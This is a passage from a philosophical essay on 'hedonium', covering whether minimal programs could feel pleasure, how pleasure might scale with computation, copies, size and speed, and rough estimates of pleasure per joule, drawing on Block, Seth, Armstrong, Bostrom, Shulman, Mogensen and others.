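Lookup tables are the most dangerous way to save computation, because a program with enough of them could give all the right outputs while doing almost none of the original computation. In the classic example, from *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side responds sensibly. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin like the current one, picks one at random and types its next sentence. It could talk to anybody for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows is its programmers'. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other.

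Block's argument is about intelligence, but something similar seems true of pleasure. To fill a table with the states of a happy mind, someone first has to work out what those states are, probably by running the mind. Any pleasure would occur at that stage, not when the states are later read from the table.

Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if each sentence had only ten possible successors, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred sentences, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Hedonium wouldn't have this problem, because it doesn't have to respond to anyone. Bostrom's minute of ecstasy unfolds the same way each time, so at a thousand steps per second it is a list of 60,000 states, and a designer who stripped the program down as far as possible would replace the mind with that list.

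Functionalists can reasonably hold that a lookup table can replace part of a program without changing the experience, as long as it replaces only what lies below the level of detail that matters for that experience. If pleasure depends only on which neurons fire and when, a table can replace the chemistry inside each neuron but not the network.

The rule faces a problem that the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised in 1989. Functionalists usually think that what a system does includes what it would have done if things had gone differently. But a program on a loop never gets a different input, so any machinery for dealing with one sits idle, and removing it changes nothing that happens. Functionalists have to say either that removing idle parts can end the pleasure or that the program feels just as good when it can only replay one series of states, and both are hard to believe. The problem is only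 theoretical for most programs, but it would matter in practice for hedonium, because anyone trying to make it efficiently would want to remove the idle parts first.

### Feeling and staying alive

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), doubts that computation of any kind is enough for consciousness. He defends biological naturalism, which for him means that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Simulating something doesn't usually produce it. For example, a computer that simulates digestion doesn't break down any food. Simulating a brain would be sure to produce feeling only if feeling were a kind of computation.

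Seth's account of emotion counts especially strongly against hedonium. He thinks the brain constantly predicts signals from inside the body, such as blood pressure, mainly to control them. On his account, emotions come from these predictions, which is why they feel good or bad rather than having shapes and locations, as visual experiences do. A program without a body has nothing to regulate or keep alive. If Seth is right, the emulation that Bostrom's savings start from probably feels nothing anyway. Hedonium would have to be alive or close to it, and living tissue uses a lot of energy to stay alive, so most of the advantage from better hardware would disappear.

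In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth also criticises a popular argument for conscious machines, which imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that behave identically. Some neurons seem to fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so he thinks a perfect replacement would need a metabolism too. That doesn't seem to follow. A chip could keep a running estimate of how much waste a real neuron would have built up, and fire when the neuron would have fired, without producing any of that waste itself, though this might be very hard to get right.

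The comparison with rain doesn't apply to every simulation. A simulated calculator really does add, as a commenter says in *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*. Seth agrees that simulating a computation reproduces it, so the dispute is over whether pleasure is more like rain or addition. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Evolution may also have tied feelings to the body because animals had to look after their bodies. That would explain where pleasure came from without showing that a mind needs a body to have it. Seth presents his arguments as reasons for doubt and doesn't claim to prove that a conscious machine is impossible.

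### What a program needs for pleasure

A conscious program might still not feel pleasure. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask what pleasure would require in language agents, AI systems that combine a language model with stored memories, goals and plans. Their answer depends on which theory of pleasure is right, and their distinctions are also useful for thinking about hedonium.

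Some philosophers tie pleasure to how an experience feels. Ben Bramble describes it as a sensation scattered in tiny bits throughout the experience, while Kagan compares it to the loudness of a sound. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see little reason to think that language agents have anything like this. A designer of hedonium could try to build it in, but on either account pleasure has to belong to an experience. There may be no pure pleasure, just as there is no loudness without a sound, so the program would need to feel at least something like the warmth of a bath.

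Other philosophers explain pleasure through desire. Richard Brandt thought an experience was pleasant if the person having it wanted it to continue. A program would then need an experience and a desire for more of it, which might not take much machinery. The dopamine-depleted rats, which enjoyed sugar without wanting it, look like a problem for Brandt's account. But Chris Heathwood, who also links pleasure to desire, distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and the rats may have lost only the disposition.

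On Timothy Schroeder's theory, pleasure represents an increase in how well one's desires are satisfied overall. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a small change might give a language agent this kind of pleasure, such as having it assess after each action how far it had advanced its goals. Representations can be mistaken, so hedonium might need only a gauge that permanently shows things getting better. But it's hard to see how the gauge could represent anything if it would show the same thing whatever happened.

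Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish pleasant sensations from being pleased that something is the case. They think a language agent could be pleased that its party went well even if it had no sensations, and they argue that a being can have well-being without being conscious. Someone who accepts both claims could value hedonium that feels nothing. It would be odd for most hedonists to want this, since they value pleasure for how it feels.

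### What makes it pleasure and not pain

Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, starts with a deliberately silly program that sets a variable called "My_happiness" as high as possible and repeats to itself that it has ultimate happiness. If the label made the program happy, then English speakers could turn a universe of maximum happiness into one of maximum suffering by swapping the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", without changing any of the computers.

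A label isn't enough to tie a program's states to what they are supposed to be about, so Armstrong suggests three signs of such a connection. The program could use its states to make good predictions. Its states could be related in such a complicated way that only one interpretation made sense. Or a state could have the right features without anyone deliberately adding them, as when an agent feels nostalgic for childhood on seeing a house like the one it grew up in.

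A program needs many working parts to meet these standards. If its happiness involves a memory, it has to store memories, retrieve them and use them in a way that an outsider would recognise as memory, whatever the code called it. It has to do this each time it runs, because a memory module that never runs is only another label. If its happiness involves expecting things to get better, its expectations must sometimes be right and sometimes wrong. A program that repeats the same minute forever would fail this test, because it would be right every time or wrong every time. Armstrong ends up with something like very happy agents living varied lives. He probably wouldn't object to those, but he doubts that "hedonium" is the best word for them.

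In the discussion that followed, Armstrong said he thought the minimum complexity would be above the human level, because the mind also needs an environment. If so, stripping down the program would save nothing, and hedonium could beat a brain only through better hardware or more intense pleasure.

The best reply is that pleasure may not need to be about anything. A Boltzmann brain, which random fluctuations assemble in empty space, could exactly match the brain of somebody thinking about Barack Obama. *Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)* argues that its thoughts wouldn't be about Obama, since nothing connects it to him. But if the person had a headache, the Boltzmann brain would probably feel the same pain. Someone lying in a warm bath with an empty mind can also feel good without predicting or remembering much. One of Armstrong's readers objected that wireheaded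 humans, or even brains in vats, would presumably feel real pleasure without having rich lives. Armstrong replied that if lobotomising them would make no noticeable difference, they might as well have been lobotomised already. That seems to assume that a mind can't feel good unless it uses its other abilities.

The reply works best for people who think pleasure is a feeling with its own nature. Functionalists still have to explain what makes a state pleasure when it doesn't lead to anything. Pleasure makes an animal stay or come back, and pain makes it leave. A program that can do neither might be in continuing bliss or inescapable agony, and its behaviour wouldn't show which, so at the extreme hedonium and dolorium could be the same program with different labels.

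*Hedonium is AI alignment*, an essay that argues for turning the universe into hedonium, ranks moments by which ones a person would choose to live again. A bare program can't make that choice, so this ranking requires a fuller mind that has been through the experience and remembers it. The essay describes hedonium as devices that simulate an enlightened monk at peak bliss, which is much more than a reward circuit.

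A designer could also keep enough machinery for the program to tend to prolong its state and resist anything that would end it. That takes more than a number in memory, but it might take very little computation, and certainly much less than Armstrong's happy agents need.

### Pearce on digital minds

Pearce doesn't think anyone could make utilitronium out of digital computers. When you watch a red ball roll past, different parts of your brain process its colour, shape and movement, yet you see one ball. Philosophers call the puzzle of how this happens the binding problem. Pearce believes that experience is the intrinsic nature of the physical world, so even simple physical things may have some trace of it. But he thinks a digital computer never binds these traces into a mind, whatever program it runs, and so has no more unified experience than a crowd of people does.

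Pearce conjectures that brains unify experience through quantum mechanics, with neurons in different places briefly sharing a single quantum state. Most physicists would be sceptical, because a warm, wet brain destroys such states almost immediately. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that they would last between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Pearce accepts that the states are extremely brief and suggests that experience consists of a rapid series of them. He has proposed testing the idea by looking for signs of interference in networks of living neurons.

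The binding problem is real, and Herzog and colleagues raise a version of it that doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. Pearce's solution is unlikely to be right. It's also unclear how much unity hedonium needs. Seeing a red ball means combining several features, but a program that felt only a uniform glow would have hardly anything to combine. If the traces of experience in a computer could be pleasant, a total utilitarian could add them up even if they didn't form a single mind. Pearce would probably answer that such traces are too slight to count as happiness.

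### Treating it as engineering

Illusionists think the problem looks harder than it is. They accept that a burnt finger hurts, but deny that the pain has the special properties many philosophers give it, such as being private, impossible to describe and physically inexplicable. On this view, pain is a kind of brain state, not something further that the brain state produces. Biologists once asked what vital force made matter alive, but there was no such force, only abilities such as growth and self-repair. Illusionists expect to find that the question of what makes a brain state feel pleasant rests on a similar mistake.

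If that's right, building hedonium is a scientific project. Researchers would find out what happens in the brain when people judge that they are enjoying themselves, including what that activity represents and what it disposes them to do, and then build the simplest thing that does the same. One illusionist who has called for such a project puts the chance that illusionism is true at about 60%, and is about 75% confident that some form of the project would be worthwhile. This person claims only that more happiness is good, other things equal, and that hedonium would be worth making if it took few resources, and doesn't want to fill the universe with it.

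Those numbers are fairly modest for a theory stated so confidently, and the project has problems even if illusionism is true. Neuroscience is far from explaining pleasure in this much detail. It might make sense to wait for better tools, although the project's advocate thinks people will need at least rough answers sooner to make decisions about the welfare of AI systems.

Researchers would also have to decide which parts of pleasure matter. People laugh when they enjoy themselves, but few of us think an animal's pleasure counts for less because it can't laugh. Designers would face the same question about each part they left out. Someone who believes there is a further fact about what the program feels can say that this fact settles the question, even if nobody can discover it. An illusionist has to defend a choice about which parts matter, and two illusionists who agree on all the neuroscience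 could disagree about whether a given program is happy.

François Kammerer has raised a deeper worry, that much of our reason for thinking pain is bad seems to come from the qualities illusionists say it lacks. If pleasure is only a set of dispositions and representations, it may be less obvious why anyone should want a galaxy full of it. Illusionists can reply that finding out what water was made of didn't make it less good to drink. But people already knew what water was good for, whereas hedonists have usually defended the value of pleasure by pointing to how it feels.

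### What evidence would help

An experiment on the program would settle very little, because the program can't describe what it feels and a designer could make it print anything. The evidence has to come mostly from people. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories that included supporters of rival theories, published a test of global workspace theory against integrated information theory. They recorded brain activity in 256 people looking at images, and the results went against important predictions of both theories. More tests like this could rule out some theories, but a theory could get every prediction about human vision right and still be wrong about a system of nine neurons. In *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness* (2020), Doerig, Schurger and Herzog argue for holding theories to stricter standards. For hedonium, the most useful standard would be to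 require a theory to explain why it counts very small systems as conscious or not.

Replacing part of someone's brain with a chip would be a more direct test. But if the chip copied the inputs and outputs perfectly, the person would say that everything felt the same whether or not it did, so we would learn mainly from failures. If careful copies of the pleasure circuits kept failing in ways that only living cells could fix, Seth's view would look more plausible. If crude copies worked and people enjoyed their food as much as before, functionalists could be more confident about coarse simulations, at least inside an otherwise intact brain.

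A better test of the stripped-down program might be to switch off a person's other faculties temporarily and ask afterwards what they felt. Drugs, seizures and deep meditation already do something like this, and people sometimes report having felt wonderful while they had little sense of self, no language and no thoughts. With finer control, researchers could remove vision, planning, language and the sense of self one at a time, leave the pleasure circuits running, and see when people stopped reporting pleasure. They couldn't test memory this way, because someone who remembered nothing might have felt nothing or might have felt pleasure and forgotten it.

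## Whether more computation means more pleasure

Even if a stripped-down program feels pleasure, doubling the computation may not double the pleasure. A designer with spare computing power could run more copies of a happy program, build a bigger one or run the same one faster. Philosophers have raised doubts about all three.

### Two brains in the same state

Suppose someone copies your brain, down to the last atom, while you are enjoying a warm bath, and both brains then go through exactly the same states. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether there are now two experiences of the bath or one experience that both brains produce. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. He sets aside whether there would be one person or two, since perhaps two people could share an experience or one person could have two.

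Bostrom argues for Duplication on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would do no harm as long as the copy stayed in step with the original, because the amount of agony wouldn't increase. Torturing someone would also add no pain if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. Bostrom finds this far-fetched.

The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, which he thinks quite likely. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone did, so if Unification were true, nobody could add pleasure or pain to the world.

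Unification would also undermine science. In an infinite universe where space has a temperature of 2.7 K, nearly all the astronomers who measure it get 2.7, but a few get 3.1 by mistake. If Duplication is true, there are far more experiences of reading 2.7 than of reading 3.1, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. But if each possible experience occurs exactly once, as Unification holds, an astronomer has no reason to think that accurate readings are more common than mistaken ones.

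Unification also makes what you feel depend on what happens in distant galaxies. Your brain might start producing experiences at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain is ever in, and stop at 10:34.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only defender of Unification Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same sensory signals. A surgeon swaps matching pieces of the two brains, one small piece at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you started as the brain on the left, you end up on the right, though there was no point at which you moved. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along, and eventually that all conscious life is a single person. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity. There are two brains throughout the operation, each producing an experience,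 whichever one we call you.

Bruno (2008), a contributor to a mailing-list discussion of the paper, called the argument from an infinite universe "wishful thinking". He thinks ethics can still matter even if every experience occurs, because some histories are rarer than others. But if each experience exists only once, its rarity has to depend on something other than the number of copies, and measuring that would serve much the same purpose as counting copies.

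Duplication doesn't solve every problem with infinity either. If infinitely many brains are already enjoying a warm bath, adding one more doesn't make the total any larger, so a total utilitarian still needs a way to compare infinite sums. But Duplication seems much more plausible than Unification, and most of the case for it doesn't depend on the universe being infinite.

### A universe full of one experience

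The choice between the two views matters for hedonium because the most efficient way to fill a galaxy with pleasure would be to find the best program and copy it. Bostrom's figures in *Superintelligence* allow for about 10⁴⁹ minds running at once, 10²⁹ around each of 10²⁰ stars. If they all played the same minute of ecstasy on a loop until the stars went out, every copy and every repetition would add to the total pleasure on Duplication. On Unification, there would be only one minute of ecstasy in total, which a single computer could have produced.

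A designer who worried that Unification might be true could make each mind slightly different. If a mind can notice n features, each of which can take two forms, it has 2ⁿ possible experiences. The stars would shine for about 10¹⁸ seconds, so the 10⁴⁹ minds would have around 1.7 × 10⁶⁵ minutes of experience in total. With 217 such features, each of those minutes could be different.

That's a small amount of variety for a mind that can see and remember, but it might be a lot for a program that feels only uniform pleasure. Guarding against Unification could therefore mean putting back some of the machinery the designer had removed. Adding variety also wouldn't help in an infinite universe, where every variation would already exist somewhere. If Unification is true, a billion identical copies of dolorium would likewise be no worse than one.

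### Slicing a computer in half

If two identical computers have two experiences, there must be a point at which one computer becomes two. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires, running a conscious program. First he draws an imaginary line down the middle of each wire, which changes nothing. Then he slides a thin sheet of insulation along the line, and does the same to the memory and the logic gates. Finally he moves the halves apart. He argues that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in, because the two halves can then respond independently. Before that, if something had blocked one side of a wire, current would have flowed around it on the other side.

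When insulation splits a thick computer into two thin ones, the total current needn't change, so the two could produce twice as much pleasure on the same power. An engineer could keep slicing until the parts were too small to work. A thick wire therefore adds no more pleasure than a thin one, and the best hardware for hedonium would use the smallest parts that work. In the formula, slicing raises the number of operations per joule, so it can't take hedonium past the Landauer limit.

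Duplicating only small parts does not add an experience. If each logic gate had a twin, but the signals from each pair merged before reaching the next pair, there would still be only one experience, because a single gate is too simple to feel anything. For larger parts, Bostrom proposes that an insulated stretch of duplicate circuitry adds an experience if it would have produced that experience on its own.

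His test also applies to his later suggestion, in *Superintelligence*, that many minds could share machinery. Suppose a thousand minds share 99% of their circuits and each has the other 1% to itself. Together they need about 11 minds' worth of computation instead of 1,000. But if the private 1% couldn't feel pleasure on its own, the test suggests that there is only one pleasure. If it could, the designer could leave out the shared 99%.

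That may be too quick, because the test was meant for duplicates that do the same thing, and the thousand minds might differ in the parts they don't share. Overlapping minds could still be distinct, just as two houses with a common wall are two houses even if neither would stand without it. Someone who counts minds this way could accept all thousand pleasures. But the more the minds share, the harder it is to see why there are a thousand pleasures rather than one pleasure connected to a thousand small unshared parts.

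### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom also imagines imperfect insulation, a sheet that lets signals through at random, so that the halves are partly independent. He argues that the amount of an experience can be fractional even without any copying.

Suppose each of a computer's gates gives the right output 99% of the time. The computer will usually fail to run its program, but on one lucky run every gate happens to give the right output. Now imagine a series of such lucky runs on less and less reliable machines, ending with one whose gates ignore their inputs and produce random outputs. The first machine runs the program and has the experience, while the last has only imitated the program by accident.

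Picking an exact level of reliability at which the experience vanishes seems arbitrary. The experience also can't fade in quality, as when bright red turns to pink, because every machine goes through the same states. Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience falls while its quality stays the same. A machine in the middle might have 0.85 of an experience. He says 0.3 of a pain is less pain than a whole one in just the sense that there is less pain when one person has it instead of two.

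He mentions the alternative that it's indeterminate whether a machine in the middle runs the program. One could also reject his description of the last machine. If an experience depends only on the states a system actually goes through, and not on what it would have done otherwise, the lucky random machine has the full experience and there's no need for fractions of an experience.

Fractions of an experience could matter to someone building hedonium because reliability takes energy. If a slightly unreliable machine had 0.9 of an experience and used half the power, it would produce more experience per unit of energy. But a program that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on gates that fail 1% of the time has essentially no chance of running correctly even for a moment. Saving energy this way is realistic only if the mind can tolerate errors, as brains do when synapses fail to pass on a signal.

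### The best size for a mind

Instead of making more copies, a designer could make each mind bigger. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether welfare grows faster or slower than cost as minds get larger. To put this in a formula, let a mind of size s cost s to run and have welfare s^a. A budget B pays for B/s minds, so

**total welfare = (B/s) × s^a = B × s^(a−1)**

If a is 1, the size of the minds makes no difference to total welfare. If a is 0.5, a mind a hundred times larger has only ten times the welfare, so it is better to build many small minds. Making each mind a million times smaller, and building a million times as many, multiplies the total by 1,000. If a is 1.5, the same change divides the total by 1,000, so it is better to build a few very large minds.

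When a is below 1, the formula implies that smaller minds are always better. But there's presumably a size below which a program feels nothing, so the best size would be just above it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, in that case, insects might already have more total capacity for welfare than humans do. When a is above 1, larger minds are better, but signal delays limit how large they can usefully be. A signal takes over 16 minutes to cross a mind as wide as the Earth's orbit, so a thought involving the whole mind would be very slow.

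Human-sized minds would produce the most welfare per unit of resources only if welfare grew faster than resource use up to our size and more slowly beyond it. Shulman and Bostrom think that would be a suspicious coincidence. Evolution didn't select our brain size to maximise awareness per unit of energy. Large heads make birth dangerous and brains need a lot of food, but neither fact has anything to do with how efficiently tissue produces pleasure.

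Two things could explain why minds of about human size would happen to be the best at producing pleasure. Pleasure might require some ability that only minds of about our size have, such as reflecting on one's own state, but then it would be doubtful that mice enjoy anything. Or the concept of well-being might be tied to human nature, so that a mind much larger or smaller than ours has less of what we mean by the word, which would be odd for a hedonist to accept. Even if human size were the best, human structure might not be, since much of the brain has little to do with how aware we are.

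### Counting neurons

Animals' brains vary widely in size, so they might seem to offer evidence about a. Several writers have suggested using the number of neurons as a rough guide to how much an animal's welfare should count. A chicken has about 220 million neurons, 1/390 of the human total. On this approach, an improvement in a chicken's welfare, measured on the chicken's own scale, counts for 1/390 as much as the same improvement in a human's.

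For hedonium, counting neurons in this way is the same as setting a to 1, if every neuron takes the same resources to run. The table shows what other values of a would imply for chickens.

| a | One chicken's capacity, as a share of a human's | Total for 390 chickens, if one human is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30% | 118 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 20 |
| 1 | 0.26% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.013% | 0.05 |

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the welfare of different species, doesn't think neuron counts should be used alone. Its full report on the subject, Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, looks for evidence that more neurons mean stronger feelings and finds no consistent pattern. In one study, people who received 20 minutes of painful stimulation a day for eight days developed more grey matter in several brain regions. In another, people with a thicker cortex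 in one region were more sensitive to heat and cold. But chronic pain usually goes with a loss of volume in regions associated with pain.

Brain scans don't support a simple rule either. Activity in certain regions tends to rise as people report more pain, but two people who both rate their pain 8 out of 10 can have quite different scans. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues trained a program to tell from a scan whether somebody was in acute physical pain, with over 90% accuracy. The program had to look for decreases in activity as well as increases. Shriver thinks this suggests that the pattern of activity matters more than the amount. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has suggested that the proportion of active neurons might matter instead of the number, in which case a small brain could suffer as intensely as a large one.

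Neuron counts are also a poor measure of computation. How much a brain can compute depends on how fast its neurons fire, how many connections they have and how far signals must travel. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, though nearly all of them are in its cerebellum. Bees have about a million, yet they play and can recognise an object by touch when they have only seen it before.

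More computing power might even weaken some feelings. Rethink Priorities notes that a person in pain can take comfort in knowing it will soon end, while a simpler animal may be unable to. Intelligence seems to be separate from intensity of feeling, and few people think a clever adult's toothache matters more than a child's.

Rethink Priorities still gives neuron counts some weight as one measure among several, partly because any feeling must require some minimum of processing. Pain, for example, seems to need at least a rough map of the body and some way to register how bad the damage is. This supports a minimum, but doesn't show how processing beyond it affects the feeling.

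None of this gives us a value for a. Chickens and humans differ in design as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. The evidence does make it hard to be confident that a is 1, which the formula for hedonium assumes when it multiplies operations by a fixed amount of pleasure. A value well below 1 would favour tiny minds and strengthen the case for hedonium.

### Running a mind faster

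Subjective speed is one of the nine routes Shulman and Bostrom list. They think a mind that fitted a thousand years of experience into one calendar year would get a thousand years' worth of well-being.

Running faster wouldn't give hedonium more pleasure per joule. A program that runs twice as fast performs the same operations in half the time, so it uses at least as much energy for each subjective minute. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of extra speed to rise roughly in proportion at first, then more steeply as hardware nears its limits. If pleasure is counted in subjective time, the most efficient hedonium would probably run slowly, since devices tend to waste more energy when they run fast.

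Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, doubts that how much a pleasure or pain matters depends on how long it seems to last. He accepts that time can seem to slow down. A driver whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took only a few seconds. One theory is that the driver's thoughts sped up relative to events outside. But Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because your thoughts are racing while you have it.

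On another theory, experience is a series of frames, like a film, and felt time depends on how many there are. Some animals may have more frames per second than we do. People see a flickering light as steady at about 60 flashes a second, while the pied flycatcher, a small bird, can see flicker at well over 100. Mogensen objects that a mind without frames seems possible. We would have to say that a minute of its pain contained no frames, one long frame or infinitely many, and none of these allows a sensible comparison with a minute of ours.

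The number of frames might matter if there were gaps of unconsciousness between them. If more frames filled the gaps, time would seem slower and there really would be more pain, because the pain would fill more clock time. But if each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, filling every gap multiplies the pain by only 1 + y/x. With frames and gaps of 50 milliseconds each, the pain could at most double. A mind could have a million times as much pain as we do in an hour this way only if we were conscious for just a millionth of our waking lives.

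The best argument for subjective time comes from simulations. Mogensen imagines a recording of everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman named Simone from birth to death. Programmers later use it to simulate her whole life, sometimes in under an hour and sometimes over decades. Every run involves the same computations and feels the same from the inside. Her pleasures seem obviously worth as much in a fast run as in a slow one.

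Mogensen replies that saying two runs "feel the same" to Simone assumes the answer. To say that she couldn't tell them apart, we have to match moments in one with moments in the other. If we match them by the clock, the runs differ, because she may be a child in one while she is an old woman in the other. If we match them by her experiences, we have already assumed that subjective time is the right measure.

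Allowing any matching at all doesn't work either. A mind with almost no memory might feel a constant pain for one second and then stop existing, while another just like it lasts two seconds. Every moment in the longer life matches one in the shorter, so neither mind could tell which life it was living, yet two seconds of pain is surely worse than one. The simplest sort of hedonium would be much like these minds, but with pleasure in place of pain.

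Using clock time would have strange results, though. If pleasure depended on clock time, slowing a program to a thousandth of its normal speed would leave the pleasure per hour unchanged but increase the pleasure per operation a thousandfold. A designer could slow the program to one step a century, and the best hedonium might be a paused computer. Mogensen could answer that experience occurs only if it unfolds at something like a normal speed. He criticises the idea that a theory of consciousness can ignore time just because abstract models of computation do.

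He isn't committed to clock time anyway, since he is open to the possibility that neither kind of duration matters in itself and that longer pains are usually worse because of some deeper property. For a functionalist, an obvious candidate is the number of steps in the conscious part of the computation. Two seconds of the constant pain take twice as many steps as one second, while all of Simone's runs take the same number. Counting steps therefore gives the intuitive answer in both cases, and it fits the formula for hedonium. Only steps that matter to the experience would have to count, since otherwise an inefficient program would produce more pleasure than an efficient one just by taking more steps.

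Philosophers haven't settled this. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the choice between objective and subjective duration as an open question. It also includes the question of whether pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are.

### How intense pleasure could get

A hedonist would most like each moment to be far more pleasant than anything a human feels, but pleasure may have a maximum intensity. Shulman and Bostrom consider the idea that pleasure can't get any stronger once it takes up all of a mind's attention and overrides every other concern. They reply that a larger mind that was "more conscious" could still contain a greater amount of this maximally intense pleasure.

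This would allow better experiences than ours, but perhaps not more pleasure per operation, since a mind might need ten times the computation to hold ten times as much maximal pleasure. The ceiling would also make small minds look attractive, because it might take little computation to fill all the attention of a mind that has very little. One could object that a pleasure that fills a tiny mind is still tiny, and this is another form of the dispute about a.

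Gómez-Emilsson thinks human pleasures already vary far more in intensity than in their scores on ordinary rating scales. He has argued that people use a ten-point scale logarithmically, so that each step up multiplies the intensity instead of adding a fixed amount. A pleasure rated 10 would then be 512 times as intense as one rated 1 if each step doubles the intensity, or a billion times as intense if each step multiplies it by ten.

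Some of the evidence comes from asking people to compare their best experiences, so, like the survey Forethought cites, it too relies partly on guesses. Even if he is right, the finding concerns states that human brains can already reach. It would increase the gain from keeping a mind permanently at its best, but it wouldn't show that greater pleasure is possible.

A logarithmic relation between computation and pleasure could also be a reason to doubt that hedonium would be intensely pleasurable. Some sensations seem to rise by equal steps when the physical stimulus increases by equal multiples. If pleasure rose with computation in the same way, and each tenfold increase in computation added one unit, a millionfold increase would add only six. People's ratings could still understate differences in pleasure, because how people report pleasure is a separate question from how much computation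 it takes to produce it.

### What experts forecast

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 73% chance that one will ever be created, and a 50% chance that one will be created by 2050.

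Survey participants also estimated how quickly the combined welfare capacity of digital minds, or roughly how much well-being they could have between them, would grow. They were asked to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. Median estimates suggested that within five years of its creation, digital minds could together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans.

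These numbers are large, but we can infer little about efficiency from them. A billion minds each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 440 gigawatts on Nvidia's B200 chips, around an eighth of the electricity the world generates. A billion human brains use 20 gigawatts. Capacity could therefore grow very quickly even if each digital mind used much more energy than a brain.

Most participants doubted that digital minds with over 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity would account for much of the total within ten years. They disagreed about whether digital minds would be happy on balance, but leaned slightly towards yes. Caviola and Saad told them to ignore any mind with much less capacity than a typical human, so the survey leaves out hedonium made of very small minds.

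Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. Someone who thinks the whole idea is confused is unlikely to work on it or fill in a long questionnaire about it. The forecasts also cover only a few years, whereas the case for hedonium concerns what would be possible with mature technology.

### Multiplying the factors

Combining the main factors gives a rough estimate of how much more pleasure a joule could produce in hedonium than in a brain. The numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts. They apply only if the program feels pleasure, every copy counts and removing part of the brain leaves the pleasure unchanged.

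For operations per joule, the low value is 1, meaning no improvement, because hedonium could be made of brain tissue if computers are worse than brains. The middle value of 7,000 assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the new hardware erases 1,000 bits per operation at room temperature. The high value of 500 million assumes the much better hardware described in *Superintelligence* and a brain that performs only 10¹³ operations a second.

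Simulating only the part of the brain needed for pleasure saves no computation in the low estimate, but reduces it 10-fold in the middle estimate and 120-fold in the high one. The high estimate would require pleasure to arise in the hedonic hotspots alone. For intensity, the low value of 1 means that the program is as happy as an average person at an average moment. The middle value of 100 means that it is always as happy as a person can be, and the high value of 10,000 means that it is much happier than that. These intensity values are guesses, and they assume that stronger pleasure needs no extra computation.

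| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Advantage when only this factor varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per joule | 1 | 7,000 | 500 million | 1,000 to 500 billion |
| Share of the brain needed | 1 | 10 | 120 | 700,000 to 84 million |
| Intensity | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 70,000 to 700 million |
| All three together | 1 | 7 million | 600 trillion | |

Hardware accounts for most of the spread, with a range of nearly nine orders of magnitude, compared with four for intensity and two for the share of the brain. But much of the uncertainty about hardware comes from uncertainty about how much a brain computes. Lowering that estimate accounts for a factor of 100 in the gap between the middle and high values, and more efficient machines account for the rest.

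The middle result of 7 million isn't a best guess, because an average over all the possibilities depends mainly on how likely the most extreme ones are, and that is where the evidence is thinnest. Someone who gave the highest combination only a one-in-a-thousand chance would get an expected advantage of at least 600 billion from that possibility alone. The factors may also depend on one another. For example, if pleasure depends on the detailed electrical activity inside neurons, a brain performs more relevant operations than the middle value assumes, and a coarse simulation wouldn't be enough to produce it.

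The relation between a mind's size and its pleasure could also change the result. Suppose the designer replaces one mind with 120 minds that each use 1/120 of its computation. If each still feels as much pleasure as the original, total pleasure rises 120-fold. If pleasure instead shrinks with size as in the formula, the total rises about 11-fold when a = 0.5, stays the same when a = 1, and falls to about an eleventh when a = 1.5.

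## How much of the universe's resources hedonium should get

Even if hedonium yielded 7 million times as much pleasure per joule as a brain, people could disagree about how much of it to make. Some think it should get all the matter and energy within reach, and others think it should get none. Several writers have proposed giving hedonium nearly everything and letting people keep a small part.

### All of it

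A hedonistic total utilitarian wants each joule to go wherever it produces the most pleasure. If that is always hedonium, hedonium should get every joule, including those that now keep people alive. Shulman and Bostrom reach the same conclusion about super-beneficiaries: if these beings existed and everyone followed a simple utilitarian rule, we would hand over all our resources and let humanity die out once we were no longer useful. Pearce suggests that classical utilitarians may therefore threaten intelligent life more than negative utilitarians, who have nothing left to do once suffering is gone. Classical utilitarians seem committed to converting all accessible matter, including humans and other animals, into hedonium.

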